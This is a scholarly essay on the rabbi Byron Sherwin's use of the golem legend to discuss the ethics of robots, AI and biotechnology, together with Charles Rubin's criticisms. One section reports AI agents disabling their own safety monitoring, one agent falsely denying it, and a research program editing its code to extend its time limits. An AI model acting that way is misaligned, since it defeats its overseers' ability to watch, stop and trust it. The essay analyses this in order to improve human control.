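# Byron L. Sherwin on robots and artificial intelligence as modern golems

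## Who Sherwin was and how he read the golem legend

Byron L. Sherwin (1946–2015) was an American Conservative rabbi and a scholar of Jewish philosophy and mysticism who applied the legend of the golem to the ethics of new technology. In Jewish legend, a golem is a creature in human form that a learned man shapes from earth and brings to life by combining Hebrew letters. In most tellings it can neither speak nor reproduce. Sherwin thought this legend was a better guide to cloning, genetic engineering, large corporations and intelligent machines than Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the story people usually cite. He wrote that robots and computers are the most common golems of our time, though he gave them far less attention than he gave embryos and crops.

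Sherwin studied under the theologian Abraham Joshua Heschel at the Jewish Theological Seminary, which ordained him, and earned a doctorate in the history of culture at the University of Chicago. He joined the faculty of Chicago's Spertus Institute in 1970 and taught there for more than forty years, according to the Forward's *Byron Sherwin, Noted Chicago Rabbi, Dies at 69*. He wrote about the golem repeatedly, starting with *The Golem Legend* (1985), a 55-page study. *In Partnership with God* (1990) has a chapter on the legend's moral implications, which Lewis Solomon, in *Sexual Issues in Jewish Law*, recommends as a helpful overview. *Jewish Ethics for the Twenty-First Century* (2000) discusses cloning and, more briefly, humans and machines. Sherwin treated the golem at book length in *Golems Among Us* (2004). *Golems in the Biotech Century* (Sherwin, 2007) condenses the argument into twelve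 pages for the journal *Zygon*, based on lectures he gave in Ontario and Chicago in 2005.

Moshe Idel, the leading historian of the golem texts, called Sherwin's 1985 study the most important attempt to connect the golem with modernity. Idel credits Sherwin with bringing in texts that Gershom Scholem, an earlier scholar of Jewish mysticism, had left out, including a passage by the Hasidic master Gershon Hanokh Leiner. According to Idel, the study mainly discussed medical advances, especially genetic engineering, alongside rabbinic opinions on whether a golem is human.

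### Two stories in the Talmud

The legend goes back to a few lines in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), which appear in English in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025). Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and cites a verse from Isaiah about sins that separate people from God. Then he makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When Zeira speaks to the man and gets no answer, he concludes that a colleague made the creature and tells it to return to its dust.

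In the story next to it, Rabbi Hanina and Rabbi Oshaia studied the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve. Each time, a calf one-third grown came into being, and they ate it.

The Talmud gives little more detail about either story. In *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* (The New Atlantis, 2013), a review essay on Sherwin, the political scientist Charles Rubin counts twenty-three Aramaic words in the Rava story. It doesn't explain why Rava made the man or why Zeira unmade him, and the word "golem" does not appear. Sherwin relies on both stories, and rather heavily on the one about the calf, because it is the only case in the Talmudic passage where someone makes a living thing in order to use it. He says the two rabbis made the calf because they were poor and had no food for the Sabbath, although the lines in Sanhedrin don't mention poverty. He then applies the story to genetically modified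 crops for hungry countries.

### Three stages of the legend

Sherwin sorts the later material into three stages. In the first, from about the third century to the eighteenth, mystics and jurists describe a golem that is passive, mute and obedient. Its maker often destroys it soon after making it, and seems to want only to prove his skill or, in some traditions, to experience communion with God.

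The second stage runs from the eighteenth century into the early twentieth. Storytellers credited the golem first to Rabbi Elijah of Chelm and then to Judah Loew of Prague, known as the Maharal, both of the sixteenth century. Yudel Rosenberg's 1909 book, which he passed off as an old manuscript, gave the Prague version its familiar shape. The golem in these stories is enormously strong, and it does chores or protects the Jews from their enemies. It can run amok, but its maker can still stop it.

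In the third stage, from the mid-twentieth century, mostly non-Jewish writers and film-makers portray the golem as a malevolent creature that overpowers its maker. Sherwin's example is the Galactic Golem, an enemy of Superman. He regards such creatures as copies of Frankenstein's monster and bases his ethics only on the first two stages.

The dates of Sherwin's stages don't hold up very well. Scholem, in the encyclopaedia entry that appears as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, finds stories of golem servants among German Jews in the fifteenth century, some three hundred years before Sherwin's second stage, and says that everyone was telling them by the seventeenth. Rubin traces the golem that escapes its master to Jacob Grimm's version, Paul Wegener's film of 1920 and a 1921 play by the Yiddish writer H. Leivick. Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* adds that the story owes its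 modern popularity far more to non-Jewish writers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than to Jewish interest in golems. It is therefore hard to separate an authentic Jewish golem from a foreign corruption of it. The stages work better as three types of golem than as three periods, and Sherwin's argument requires only the types.

### The argument from an unfinished world

Put in logical order (the 2007 article starts with the third step), the argument goes like this:

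1. God left creation unfinished.
2. Human beings may complete it, and in doing so they imitate God without usurping God's place.
3. Making new kinds of beings is one way of completing it, so it is permissible.
4. Making them carries risk, but risk does not make catastrophe inevitable.

Sherwin starts with Genesis 2:3, where the Hebrew has an odd extra verb and says God rested from the work that he "created to make". Sherwin reads the phrase as "created to be made", meaning that God supplied the raw materials and expected people to keep working on them. He finds the same idea in the historical Rabbi Loew, who wrote that everything God created needs completion and repair. Rubin reports that *Golems Among Us* also uses a parable about a king who leaves his servants flour, flax and grapes, then rewards the servant who turns them into useful goods and punishes the one who only guards them.

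Loew also supplies the second step. He argued that people bring about things that nature had not contained before, but do so through activities that occur in nature, so it is as if those things had entered the world in order to be created. Sherwin draws on Loew's theology, knowing that the historical Loew had no connection with the golem legend, which storytellers attached to him long after his death.

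In the third step, Sherwin points out that Jewish law does not forbid what Rava did, or what the makers of the calf did. He quotes Menahem ha-Meiri, a fourteenth-century commentator on the Talmud, who held that someone who knew how to make creatures without natural procreation might do so, because anything natural is permitted. This supports a narrower claim than Sherwin sometimes seems to want. The surrounding discussion in Sanhedrin concerns forbidden magic, and Meiri establishes only that this sort of making doesn't fall under the ban. The golem stories therefore support only a permission, and Sherwin's stronger language about a "divine mandate" to improve the world has to rest on Genesis and Loew. He also limits the permission by purpose. He would forbid bioengineering for weapons of mass destruction, and would allow, perhaps even require, bioengineering that preserves health.

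For the fourth step Sherwin cites a rabbinic saying about whether anyone should give up a bee's honey for fear of its sting. In the better-known form of the saying, which the medieval commentator Rashi quotes on Numbers 22:12, one refuses both, telling the insect, "neither your honey nor your sting". Sherwin's historical evidence is stronger. In the early 1970s many people opposed recombinant DNA research for fear that an engineered germ would escape from a laboratory, and opinion began to shift once the technique yielded synthetic insulin. In 1978, the year of the first test-tube baby, the Illinois legislature declared in vitro fertilisation a form of child abuse, but by 2007 clinics were doing it routinely. These two cases refute the claim that frightening technologies must end in disaster, though they are weak evidence of how likely disaster is with the next one.

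Sherwin adds two conditions: makers need wisdom as well as skill, and they should not make what they cannot control. He supports the first with Hebrew numerology. The letters of "golem" in one spelling (3 + 30 + 40) and those of *hokhmah*, "wisdom" (8 + 20 + 40 + 5), both add up to 73.

### Why not Frankenstein

Shelley subtitled her novel "The Modern Prometheus", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods, and Sherwin interprets the novel through that subtitle. In his reading, Victor Frankenstein invades a divine realm and uses a power he has no right to hold, and ruin follows. Sherwin sees this plot behind much modern opposition to biotechnology, including talk of "Frankenfood" and the objections of the bioethicist Leon Kass and the Roman Catholic Church. People who think this way call a new technique unnatural, accuse its makers of playing God and expect catastrophe. The golem stories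 raise the same questions about making life and taking responsibility for it, but the rabbi who makes a golem is not trespassing on God's domain, and he can undo his work when things go wrong. Sherwin wants a story in which making something dangerous can be legitimate but then requires care.

Some literary scholars hold that the golem legend influenced Shelley. Sherwin finds "no definitive evidence" for this and thinks the influence ran the other way, from *Frankenstein* to recent golem stories. His caution seems right, though the dates make the influence possible, since Grimm published his golem tale in 1808 and Shelley published her novel in 1818. The golem did influence the 1931 film of *Frankenstein*, in which Boris Karloff modelled the monster's movements on Wegener's golem, as Thorstensen (2017) notes in *Creating Golems*. Sherwin gives the independence of the two stories more weight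 than he needs to. Even if Shelley had known a golem tale, she would still have written a different story, and he is interested in the difference in attitude between the two.

### Rubin's objections

Sherwin often described human beings as God's partners in the work of creation. The phrase comes from the Talmud, Shabbat 10a, where a judge who judges with complete truth, even for a single hour, counts "as if" he had become God's partner in creation ("as though" in *The Cambridge Companion to Jewish Theology*). Rubin observes that "as if" makes the claim more modest, and that the judge earns the comparison by discernment rather than by inventing anything.

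Rubin is right about the passage in Shabbat 10a, but Sherwin does not need it. In his 2007 article, he makes the case from Genesis 2:3 and Loew instead. Rubin also grants that the general view is not at all unorthodox, and finds similar sentiments in Rabbi Jonathan Sacks and the Lubavitcher Rebbe.

Rubin's second criticism is more serious. Loew placed human creativity within an order ruled by God and directed by religious law. Without the references to God, nearly any transhumanist (someone who hopes to remake humanity through technology) could agree with what Loew wrote. Sherwin condemned transhumanists for wanting to merge people with machines, yet he welcomed genetic engineering, which on Rubin's account applies the same logic to molecules. If the world needs completing, Sherwin needs a way to distinguish completing it from rebelling against it, and "created to be made" doesn't provide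 one. His answer is wisdom, but the golem makers of the tradition gained theirs through a lifetime of piety and study, and Rubin notes that Sherwin has no plan for engineers to study at a yeshiva first.

Sherwin looks to the golem for practical guidance about useful inventions, but most traditional golems had no practical use. Scholem says the same of the early sources, and Bilski, in *Jewish Mysticism*, writes that for the medieval mystics the procedure mattered more than any purpose a golem could serve. Sherwin concedes this about his own first stage. He can cite the calf, which Rubin admits is stronger support for him, and the servant golems, which are older than either Sherwin's or Rubin's argument suggests. But the calf is weaker evidence than it seems, because Scholem describes a twelfth-century retelling in which the sages made it purely as an act of contemplation and forgot everything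 they had learned as soon as they wanted to eat it.

The main problem with Sherwin's argument is that he takes the permission to make a golem from one set of texts and the idea of a useful golem from another. A jurist who permits making a golem as a mystical exercise does not necessarily permit making one for labor. Sherwin could reply that Meiri's rule covers anything natural, whatever its purpose. That may settle the legal question, but it doesn't make the early golem legend a story about technology.

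Rubin's last objection starts from the golem's silence. Rava says that the righteous could create a world, but he can only produce a man who cannot answer a question. In one of the rare stories where a golem speaks, it rebukes its maker, the prophet Jeremiah, because people will now say that there is no God in the world but Jeremiah. He accepts the rebuke and decides that one should study how to make a golem but not make one. Rubin concludes that the golem represents the limits of what humans can make, so it is an odd symbol for people who want to improve on nature.

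Sherwin has a partial answer. He treats the missing faculties as part of what a golem is, and the inability to reproduce as a safeguard. The idea of completing creation also doesn't require anyone to match God's work, since a mute servant can still carry water. But on this answer, the golem illustrates a doctrine that Sherwin got from somewhere else. Rubin complains that it is often unclear whether Sherwin draws his conclusions from the legend or reads the legend in light of them, and here he seems to be reading it in light of them. Thorstensen would not object, since he holds that golem stories get their meaning from how people use them. If Thorstensen is right, the legend has little authority of its own against a reader who prefers Jeremiah's golem to Rabbi Loew's.

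### How much of this concerns machines

Very little of Sherwin's discussion of the golem is about machines. In the 2007 article he gives them a paragraph near the beginning, on how Scholem and the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared computers with golems, and another short one near the end, which includes a sentence on a medieval legend that the poet Solomon ibn Gabirol built the first mechanical golem. He mentions artificial intelligence once more, in a list of technologies that blur the boundary of what is human. He spends about two pages on genetically modified food. The Loew quotation about things "not previously found in nature" is on page 120 of his 2000 book, *Jewish Ethics for the Twenty-First Century*, in the chapter on cloning and reproductive biotechnology, according to the table of contents.

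*Golems Among Us* has more on machines, judging by its reviews. Rubin quotes it on "mechanical golems", where Sherwin worries mainly about people: "the more we think of ourselves as machines, the more machinelike we will become". The Forward's *Letting Loose the Golem on Society's Dilemmas* praises the book's central idea as truly original but finds the chapters hastily joined. It also criticizes Sherwin for relying almost entirely on newspaper articles and other secondary sources for subjects outside Jewish law, mysticism and the ethics connected with them. This criticism applies most to the technological chapters.

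The argument about unfinished creation applies fairly easily to machines. The rabbis Sherwin cites were defending the making of living things, which is much harder to justify than building a calculating device, since few people have ever thought that building one usurps the place of God.

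## The golem that ran amok and the control of machines

Sherwin's advice about controlling machines depends on a later part of the legend, in which a golem becomes dangerous and its maker must destroy it. Storytellers first told this story about Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, who died in 1583. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, traces its outline to a letter, printed in 1674, by Christoph Arnold, a Christian poet in Germany.

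Arnold says that Jews made silent clay men to help with the housework. Each starts out very small but grows a little every day until it is stronger than its makers, who then become afraid and remove one letter from the word that keeps it alive. Rabbi Elijah waited too long to do this. His golem had grown so tall that he could no longer reach its forehead, so he ordered it to take off its boots, and when it bent down he erased the letter. The golem turned back into clay, which fell on the rabbi and crushed him.

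The word on the forehead is *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", spelled aleph, mem, tav. Without the aleph it reads *met*, "dead". According to Scholem's entry in the Jewish Virtual Library, this device is older than the idea of a dangerous golem. Medieval mystics also used another method, in which they walked around the figure reciting combinations of letters, then undid their work by walking the other way and reciting the same letters in reverse. In these accounts a golem is no harder to stop than to start, but the Chelm story adds the idea that stopping it can get harder over time.

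Elijah's descendants told a milder story, which Rabbi Jacob Emden heard from his father and wrote down in 1748. Elijah sees the golem growing, fears that it will destroy the world and pulls the divine name from its forehead. The golem scars his face in the struggle, but he survives. A Polish kabbalist (a student of Jewish mysticism) who wrote at about the same time describes no danger. In that account the golem does heavy work for years, until Elijah takes the name from its neck "for a certain reason" and it falls to dust. Arnold's is the earliest written version, but all three date from at least ninety years after Elijah's death, so it is hard to say which is closest to what people first told.

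### How the story moved to Prague

The famous story of the runaway golem is about Rabbi Loew of Prague, who died in 1609, but nobody in his lifetime seems to have connected him with a golem. Scholem thinks that storytellers transferred the tale from Elijah to Loew in the second half of the eighteenth century. Lüdicke, in the exhibition catalogue chapter *Legendary Prague*, dates the connection to two hundred years after Loew's death. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, found the earliest known written version in an 1834 novel by Seligmann Kohn, along with the first versions of two other well-known legends about Loew.

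The Prague writers who took up the story after Kohn were young Jewish reformers, and at least one of them already thought of the golem as a machine. In an 1846 collection, the physician and folklorist Leopold Weisel described Loew as "a skilled mechanic who made himself an automaton", in Gelbin's translation. This early version is cheerful, and the rabbi comes to no harm. The comparison between golems and machines that Sherwin credits to Wiener and Scholem in the 1960s was therefore already more than a century old.

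In the best-known Prague version, the golem works all week, and every Friday Loew takes the slip of parchment with God's name out of its mouth so that it will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets. *The Postmodern Golem* (Joffe, 2012) mentions an early telling in which this enrages the golem. In the Jewish Museum Berlin's summary, it smashes buildings, flings boulders and uproots trees until Loew pulls out the parchment and it crumbles. Loew is so frightened that he resolves never to make another.

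This rampage has very little to do with Yudel Rosenberg's 1909 book, though many readers assume it comes from there. According to Humanities' *Golem Revival* (2008), the book's twenty stories came from Rosenberg's imagination, not from any legend. In most of them, the rabbi and his golem outwit a priest who is trying to frame the Jews for ritual murder. Rubin finds only a hint of the runaway plot in the book. Grimm's 1808 retelling of Arnold, Leivick's play and Wegener's film did much more to spread that plot. In the film, the golem falls under demonic control, and a small girl, not the rabbi, stops it.

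The Jewish Review of Books describes a stranger version that the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz had already published in 1893. His golem defends the Jews of Prague, then keeps killing Gentiles until the Jews beg their rabbi to deactivate it, because otherwise no Gentiles will be left to heat their ovens on the Sabbath. Peretz meant this as satire on Jewish timidity. It is also the only one of these stories in which the golem is dangerous because it does its job too thoroughly.

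### Where Sherwin and Rubin disagree

Sherwin places the runaway golem in the second of his three stages, which begins in the eighteenth century, and treats it as a Jewish development of older Jewish material. Rubin acknowledges that questions of control come up "very rarely" in early modern stories, but regards the golem that escapes and wreaks havoc as mostly a modern addition in the style of *Frankenstein*. He thinks Sherwin reads the older sources in light of the later stories.

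The dates don't fully support either Sherwin or Rubin. Arnold's letter predates Sherwin's second stage. It also predates *Frankenstein* by almost a century and a half, so the golem that turns on its maker can't be an imitation of Shelley. Rubin is right about the havoc, though. The golem of Chelm doesn't wreck anything and is dangerous only because of its size. It is harder to settle how Jewish the story is. Gelbin thinks the modern golem came at least partly from Christian authors, some of whom used it as evidence of Jewish sorcery, but Emden got the tale from his own family.

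Sherwin's claim that the second-stage golem "always remains under the control of its creator" is a more important problem. In the same passage he says this golem can run amok and endanger its maker, so by control he must mean only that the maker can still shut it down. Elijah was able to shut his golem down, but in the oldest version of the story it killed him. Emden's version and the usual Prague story fit Sherwin's description better, because the maker survives. But Sherwin needs "always", since this is how he distinguishes a golem from Frankenstein's monster. The stories support only the weaker claim that the maker can usually stop the golem, sometimes at great cost, and more easily if he acts early.

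### Rules for makers

Sherwin draws several rules from the legend. He states them for makers of golems in general and illustrates them mostly with examples from biotechnology, so applying them in detail to machines goes beyond what he wrote. But near the end of his 2007 article, he makes the connection himself. He writes that as people come to live with machines and rely on them, they face every day the golem-maker's challenge of keeping what they made for protection from harming them and what they made as a servant from becoming their master.

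Sherwin's most basic rule is that makers should not create anything they cannot control. Elijah would have passed this test on the day he made his golem, because it was very small. He lost control gradually, as it visibly grew. To be useful, the rule has to apply for as long as the creature exists, and the maker has to have some idea beforehand of how it will change. An inspection at the beginning would also miss the problem with a machine whose abilities increase after people start using it.

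Sherwin also observes that golems cannot reproduce, and he says one reason is to prevent them from multiplying out of control. This is his own interpretation, since the runaway stories involve only a single golem. Other readers, including Rubin, take the limitation as a sign of how little human makers can do. Sherwin's concern may matter more for machines than for golems, because anyone with access to a program can copy it in moments, and switching off one copy does nothing to the others. The Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", saw this difference when he called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production", in a remark that Gelbin quotes. In the play, the robots revolt and kill their masters. Golems are made without the power to multiply, but the builders of a computer system would have to add that restriction and maintain it, and Sherwin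 does not discuss how they might do so.

Sherwin's third rule is to join wisdom to skill. Makers should ask whether a thing is wise to make as well as whether they can make it. He supports this rule with numerology. The letter values of the Hebrew words for "golem" and "wisdom" each add up to 73, a match he calls "not coincidental". The match is a way of remembering the rule, but it proves nothing about golems or machines. It works only with one spelling of "golem", as he says himself, and the common spelling, with an extra vav, adds up to 79. The Hebrew word for "camel" also adds up to 73, because it has the same three letters as the shorter spelling of "golem".

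Sherwin's definition of wisdom is also rather thin. In *Golems Among Us* he describes it as knowing what to do with our knowledge and abilities, and when, whether and why to use them. Rubin admires him for raising these questions, but says somebody then has to answer them. A team deciding whether to release a powerful program would learn from Sherwin to ask why it wants to, but not which reasons are good enough.

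The danger that machines will become our masters differs from the danger that they will run amok, and erasing the letter is less help against it. Sherwin worried about human autonomy and "its surrender to machines", a phrase Rubin quotes from the book. People who surrender their autonomy do so willingly and may not want to switch anything off. Joffe thinks this surrender is well under way. He describes airbags, heart monitors and cell phones as dull automata that have lulled their users, much as Loew's golem at first put him at ease, and he complains that modern people have no letter to erase. That is false for most single devices, since anyone can turn off a phone. It is closer to the truth for a system that a hospital or an army depends on, because switching it off also does harm.

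### Knowing when to stop

The rule Sherwin seems to have cared about most is to know when to stop. His model is God, who stopped creating and rested on the seventh day. The verse about that rest, Genesis 2:3, is also his source for the phrase "created to be made", so he finds both permission to create and a limit on creating in the same verse.

In a passage from *Golems Among Us* that Rubin quotes, Sherwin also says people should stop creating when the things they made to defend themselves threaten to harm or destroy them, when their artifacts run amok, and when their servants become their masters. He says they should also stop when power and greed weaken their moral judgment, when the lust for knowledge gets in the way of wisdom, and when they begin to value their products more than themselves.

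Rubin replies, a little drily, that a wise maker should be able to stop long before things get this bad. This is a fair criticism of the signals that concern the creatures. Once an artifact has run amok or a servant has become a master, it is too late to prevent the harm by ceasing to create, and in the second case the maker may not even be able to stop. A threat of harm is an earlier sign, but Sherwin doesn't say how serious the threat has to be.

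The signals that concern the makers are better in this respect, because greed can set in long before anything goes wrong. But if greed has weakened the makers' judgment, they will probably not notice, though they are the people who most need to. Sherwin would therefore need someone outside the project to watch for these signals, and someone with the power to act on them. He complained about corporations and wanted the law to restrain them, which suggests that he would have accepted this.

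Rubin's point that the golem makers had a lifetime of piety and study behind them, and that engineers do not, also counts against the stopping rule. He thinks this discipline may be why the tradition foresees so few problems. Modern engineers are no better or worse than other people, and proposals for even modest limits on their research draw warnings about lost intellectual freedom and competitive disadvantage. Rubin says people have to control themselves before they can control their golems.

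Rubin is probably right that Sherwin's idea of wisdom is too easy to acquire, but the runaway stories don't support his confidence in the old discipline. Elijah and Loew were both famous for their holiness, yet in the stories Elijah waits too long and Loew forgets. Rubin's own essay also suggests a simpler explanation for why the early golems were safe. Most of them had no practical use, and their makers destroyed them soon after making them, so they had little chance to cause trouble, however pious or careless their makers were.

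One story does meet Rubin's demand that wisdom be applied early. The Gaon of Vilna, the leading Talmudic scholar of the eighteenth century, told a disciple that he had begun to make a golem as a boy. He stopped before it existed because he saw a vision, which he took as a sign from heaven that he was too young. The legend offers a stricter rule than any on Sherwin's list: the maker must be fit for the work before starting. Engineers would need some other way to find out that they are not ready.

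### When the maker cannot see the danger

All of Sherwin's signals depend on somebody being able to see what is happening. Elijah could see his golem getting taller every day in his own house, and his mistake was to wait. A machine may give no such warning. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that October. In each, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine coding instructions as permission to do so. One agent then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

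These cases are far from a rampage. People at the company found out what had happened, and nothing in the report suggests that they were unable to shut the agents down. The cases matter for Sherwin's rule because a company would rely on monitoring to learn that something was wrong. It is as if the maker could no longer see the golem growing. The false denial also has no parallel in the runaway stories, because their golems cannot speak. A maker in this position could sincerely follow Sherwin's advice, watch for every signal on his list and see none of them.

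The legend includes a safeguard that Sherwin does not mention in his 2007 article. Loew deactivated his golem every Friday, whatever it had been doing that week. He did so because the golem was not supposed to work on the Sabbath, but the practice would also have protected him, since a stop at a fixed time does not require anyone to notice that control is slipping. The early mystics went further and took the golem apart as soon as they had finished with it. Sherwin comes near to this idea when he writes that corporations, like a golem, may be destroyed when they have outlived their purpose as well as when they have become destructive.

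Shutting machines down on a fixed schedule has obvious drawbacks. Companies build machines to keep using them, and a system that runs a power grid cannot shut down every Saturday. A scheduled shutdown also works only if the maker carries it out, and Loew's golem ran amok the one time he forgot.

In *What, if not golems?*, a 2025 column for the Dayton Jewish Observer, Kwiatek applies Sherwin's rule directly to artificial intelligence, recommending "knowing when to stop" as a principle for people who build AI. The phrase is Sherwin's, but most of the sentence that Kwiatek attributes to him is Rubin's paraphrase, and the column leaves out Rubin's complaint that the stopping comes too late. The sequel, *The tipping point*, is more practical. It notes that some golem stories hint that the rabbi decided beforehand whether he really needed a golem, which tasks only the golem should do, and what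 would show that it had served its purpose. For AI, it mentions human oversight, liability rules, isolated environments for running code, and kill switches.

Settling such questions in advance improves on Sherwin's list because the maker depends less on noticing trouble later. But the same column describes The AI Scientist, a research program from 2024 that in early trials tried to modify its own code to extend the time limits on its experiments. A fixed stopping time doesn't protect against a program that can change the timer. The people running it would have to keep the timer out of the program's reach, even as the program became more capable.

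## The golem in the prayer quorum: what machines are and what their makers owe

Advice about when to switch off a golem assumes that switching it off wrongs nobody. Rabbi Zevi Ashkenazi (1660–1718) defended that assumption in a responsum, a written ruling on a question of Jewish law. In it he considered whether a golem can count toward a minyan, the quorum of ten that Jews need for communal prayer. Sherwin uses this responsum as his main authority on the legal standing of artificial beings. A writer in Jewish Vues complains that much Jewish discussion of artificial intelligence still starts with the golem's legal status and often goes no further.

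Sherwin dates the responsum to the seventeenth century. Ashkenazi may have written it then, but the firm date is 1712, when Solomon Proops printed Ashkenazi's responsa in Amsterdam, according to *Shailoth U'Teshuvoth* (2017) from the auction house Kestenbaum.

### Ashkenazi's ruling

In *Chakham Tzvi* 93, Ashkenazi asked whether a man made by means of the Book of Creation could be one of the ten required for prayers like Kaddish. He asked because he had heard that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm made such a man.

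He saw an argument on each side. In Leviticus 22:32 God demands to be sanctified among "the children of Israel", and a golem does not obviously belong to them. But according to the Talmud, whoever brings up an orphan counts as the child's parent. The evidence is a verse about the five sons of Michal, who raised them although her sister Merav bore them. By the same reasoning, a golem might be the offspring of the righteous men who made it, and so an Israelite.

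Ashkenazi decided whether a golem could count in a prayer quorum from the story in which Rabbi Zeira killed a man Rava had created, telling it to return to its dust. Ashkenazi held that this was not murder, because the ban on bloodshed in Genesis 9:6 protects only a "human within a human", meaning someone who formed in a mother's womb. But Zeira still should not have destroyed something useful, and a creature that could complete a quorum would have been useful. Ashkenazi concluded that since Zeira did destroy it, it could not have counted.

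Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* gives a simpler version, in which the creature cannot have been human because nobody considered Zeira a murderer. This reverses the argument of Ashkenazi, who concedes the point about murder in passing and bases his ruling on usefulness. That makes the ruling rather weak. Zeira might have destroyed the man because he disliked magic or had plenty of neighbors to pray with. Ashkenazi never explains what a golem lacks that a member of a quorum needs.

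The concession has mattered more than the ruling, but it is not very secure either. Ashkenazi admits that the verse has other interpretations, and *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019) describes two of them. A committee of Conservative rabbis approved this responsum by eighteen votes to none. The Talmudic rabbi Ishmael used the same words to forbid non-Jews to perform abortions, and the scholar Nadav Berman Shifman uses them against autonomous weapons, since they allow human blood to be shed only "by man". The womb test also gives strange results. Adam would fail it, and so would a child from an artificial womb, which Sherwin thought might be coming, yet hardly anyone would deny that killing such a child is murder.

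### Emden and Leiner

Jacob Emden (1697–1776), Ashkenazi's son, could not see why his father had been in doubt. Jewish law does not count a deaf-mute, an insane person or a child toward the prayer quorum of ten, and Emden thought a golem plainly ranked below all three, because they have at least some understanding and the child will gain more. Nevins prints Emden's Hebrew text.

Rava had sent his man to Zeira, which suggested to Emden that it might be able to hear, and the law treats a person who hears but cannot speak as fully competent. Emden answered that a creature able to hear would also have been able to speak, so Rava's man must have followed hints and gestures, as a dog does when trained to carry things. Emden concluded that it was a beast in human form, no different from the calf that two other rabbis made and ate, and that killing it was no transgression.

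Emden himself says that killing a deaf-mute or a child is murder, though neither counts toward the ten needed for a quorum. Exclusion from the quorum therefore does not settle whether a being may be killed. To justify killing a golem, Emden needs the further claim that it has only an animal's life.

His reasons are also much more vulnerable to new technology than his father's. *Sefaria's Do Androids Dream of Electric Minyans?*, a collection of texts for study, places the responsum alongside Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation and Descartes's 1637 argument that no machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. Chatbots now routinely give such answers. Nevins (2023), in *Thinking about AI*, admits that language models surprised even people who had studied the subject for years. A machine that could answer Zeira would still not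 satisfy Ashkenazi, because it has no mother, but Emden would need a new argument.

The dissenter is Gershon Hanokh Leiner of Radzyn, a nineteenth-century Hasidic master. According to Sherwin, Leiner held that a golem has the potential to become a human person in every respect. Sherwin sides with the majority, for whom a golem has no human status "as long as" it remains a golem, but that wording leaves open whether it could become human. At the end of the same article, Sherwin cites a rabbinic tradition in which Adam was a golem before he was a man. If so, being a golem cannot rule out becoming human, at least when God is the maker.

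### A species of their own

Sherwin drew from the responsum the general question of whether an artificial person can have the legal status of a natural one. Ashkenazi's question was narrower, though his remark about bloodshed partly addresses the general one.

In a passage of *Golems Among Us* that The Forward quotes, Sherwin wrote that we do not expect our children to be our duplicates, so we should not expect it of our creations. He thought intelligent machines could be "a species of their own, with their own unique status". On this view, a machine is neither a failed human nor a mere object, and the Turing test matters much less because it measures how well a machine imitates us.

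Sherwin's third category is a sensible way out of a stale argument, because a machine could talk perfectly and still be a very different sort of thing from a person. But the category is his own. Ashkenazi only put the golem outside the class of human beings, and Emden put it among the animals. Sherwin also says that a machine should not have a human being's standing, which is equally true of a simple appliance, but he doesn't say what its "unique status" should be.

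Sherwin was more definite that human beings should remain human. He warned about people becoming machinelike and, in a passage that Rubin quotes, feared "the physical and spiritual suicide of the human race". His warning is partly a psychological claim, and Rubin quotes no evidence for it. In a lecture reported in The Jewish Chronicle's *What can rabbis say in an age of driverless cars*, Nevins describes a more ordinary way people could become machinelike. Algorithms finish people's sentences and choose their books and television, and he worries that "we're forgetting to live our own lives". He proposes the Sabbath, a day without screens, as a remedy.

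Sherwin rejected merging people with machines for related reasons. He thought it violated human nature and freedom, and he traced the wish for it to an old Western contempt for the body and a refusal to accept death. Rubin thinks the genetic engineering that Sherwin welcomed rests on the same logic as merging with machines, and finds this inconsistency elsewhere in the book too. Sherwin compared giving up stem cell research to removing the fire extinguishers from a burning building, and transhumanists make the same kind of plea for their own projects. He criticized transhumanists for leading a revolt against mortality but did not raise that criticism when he discussed cloning.

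Rubin's objection works against a distinction between genetic engineering and merging with machines. Nobody thinks a patient with a pacemaker is less human, while a large enough change to an embryo's genes might produce someone very unlike us. Sherwin could instead distinguish between healing people and replacing them, which fits his habit of judging a technique by its purpose. He would then have to accept some mergers, reject some genetic engineering, and say where healing ends.

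### Responsibility for what a golem does

In the Center for Modern Torah Leadership's *Parshat Vayigash 5783* (2022), a man named Yoni Kohenson asks a rabbi what responsibilities programmers and users have for the actions of artificial intelligences, and what responsibilities they have toward the AIs themselves. Sherwin says a good deal about the first question but almost nothing about the second.

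His fullest example is the business corporation. English and American law has long defined a corporation as an artificial person, and Sherwin therefore considers it a golem, a person without a soul. Since 1886 the United States Supreme Court has given corporations constitutional protections that once belonged only to human beings. In Sherwin's view, corporations use these protections to override the rights of actual people, while escaping punishment for crimes that would put a person on trial. He applies Ashkenazi's ruling to them and argues that an artificial person should not have a natural person's status. He would go further and stop calling corporations persons of any kind.

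In the book, as Rubin describes it, Sherwin proposes to treat a corporation as Jewish law would, as a partnership, so that its owners and managers are directly liable for its wrongdoing. But Sherwin regards stockholders as creditors of the partnership, and lenders do not normally pay for a borrower's misdeeds, so most of the liability would seem to fall on the managers. He also does not mention that legal personhood helps victims by letting them sue the corporation itself and collect from its assets. Ashkenazi's responsum does not address liability, so a judge could agree with all of it and still protect the stockholders.

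Applied to machines, the proposal would give an AI system no rights of its own and make the company behind it pay for the harm it does. Sherwin does not spell this out in his 2007 article, but it follows fairly naturally. Machines are a simpler case than corporations because they have no human members whose rights might get lost. The proposal would also rule out the excuse that the machine did it, an excuse Norbert Wiener had already anticipated.

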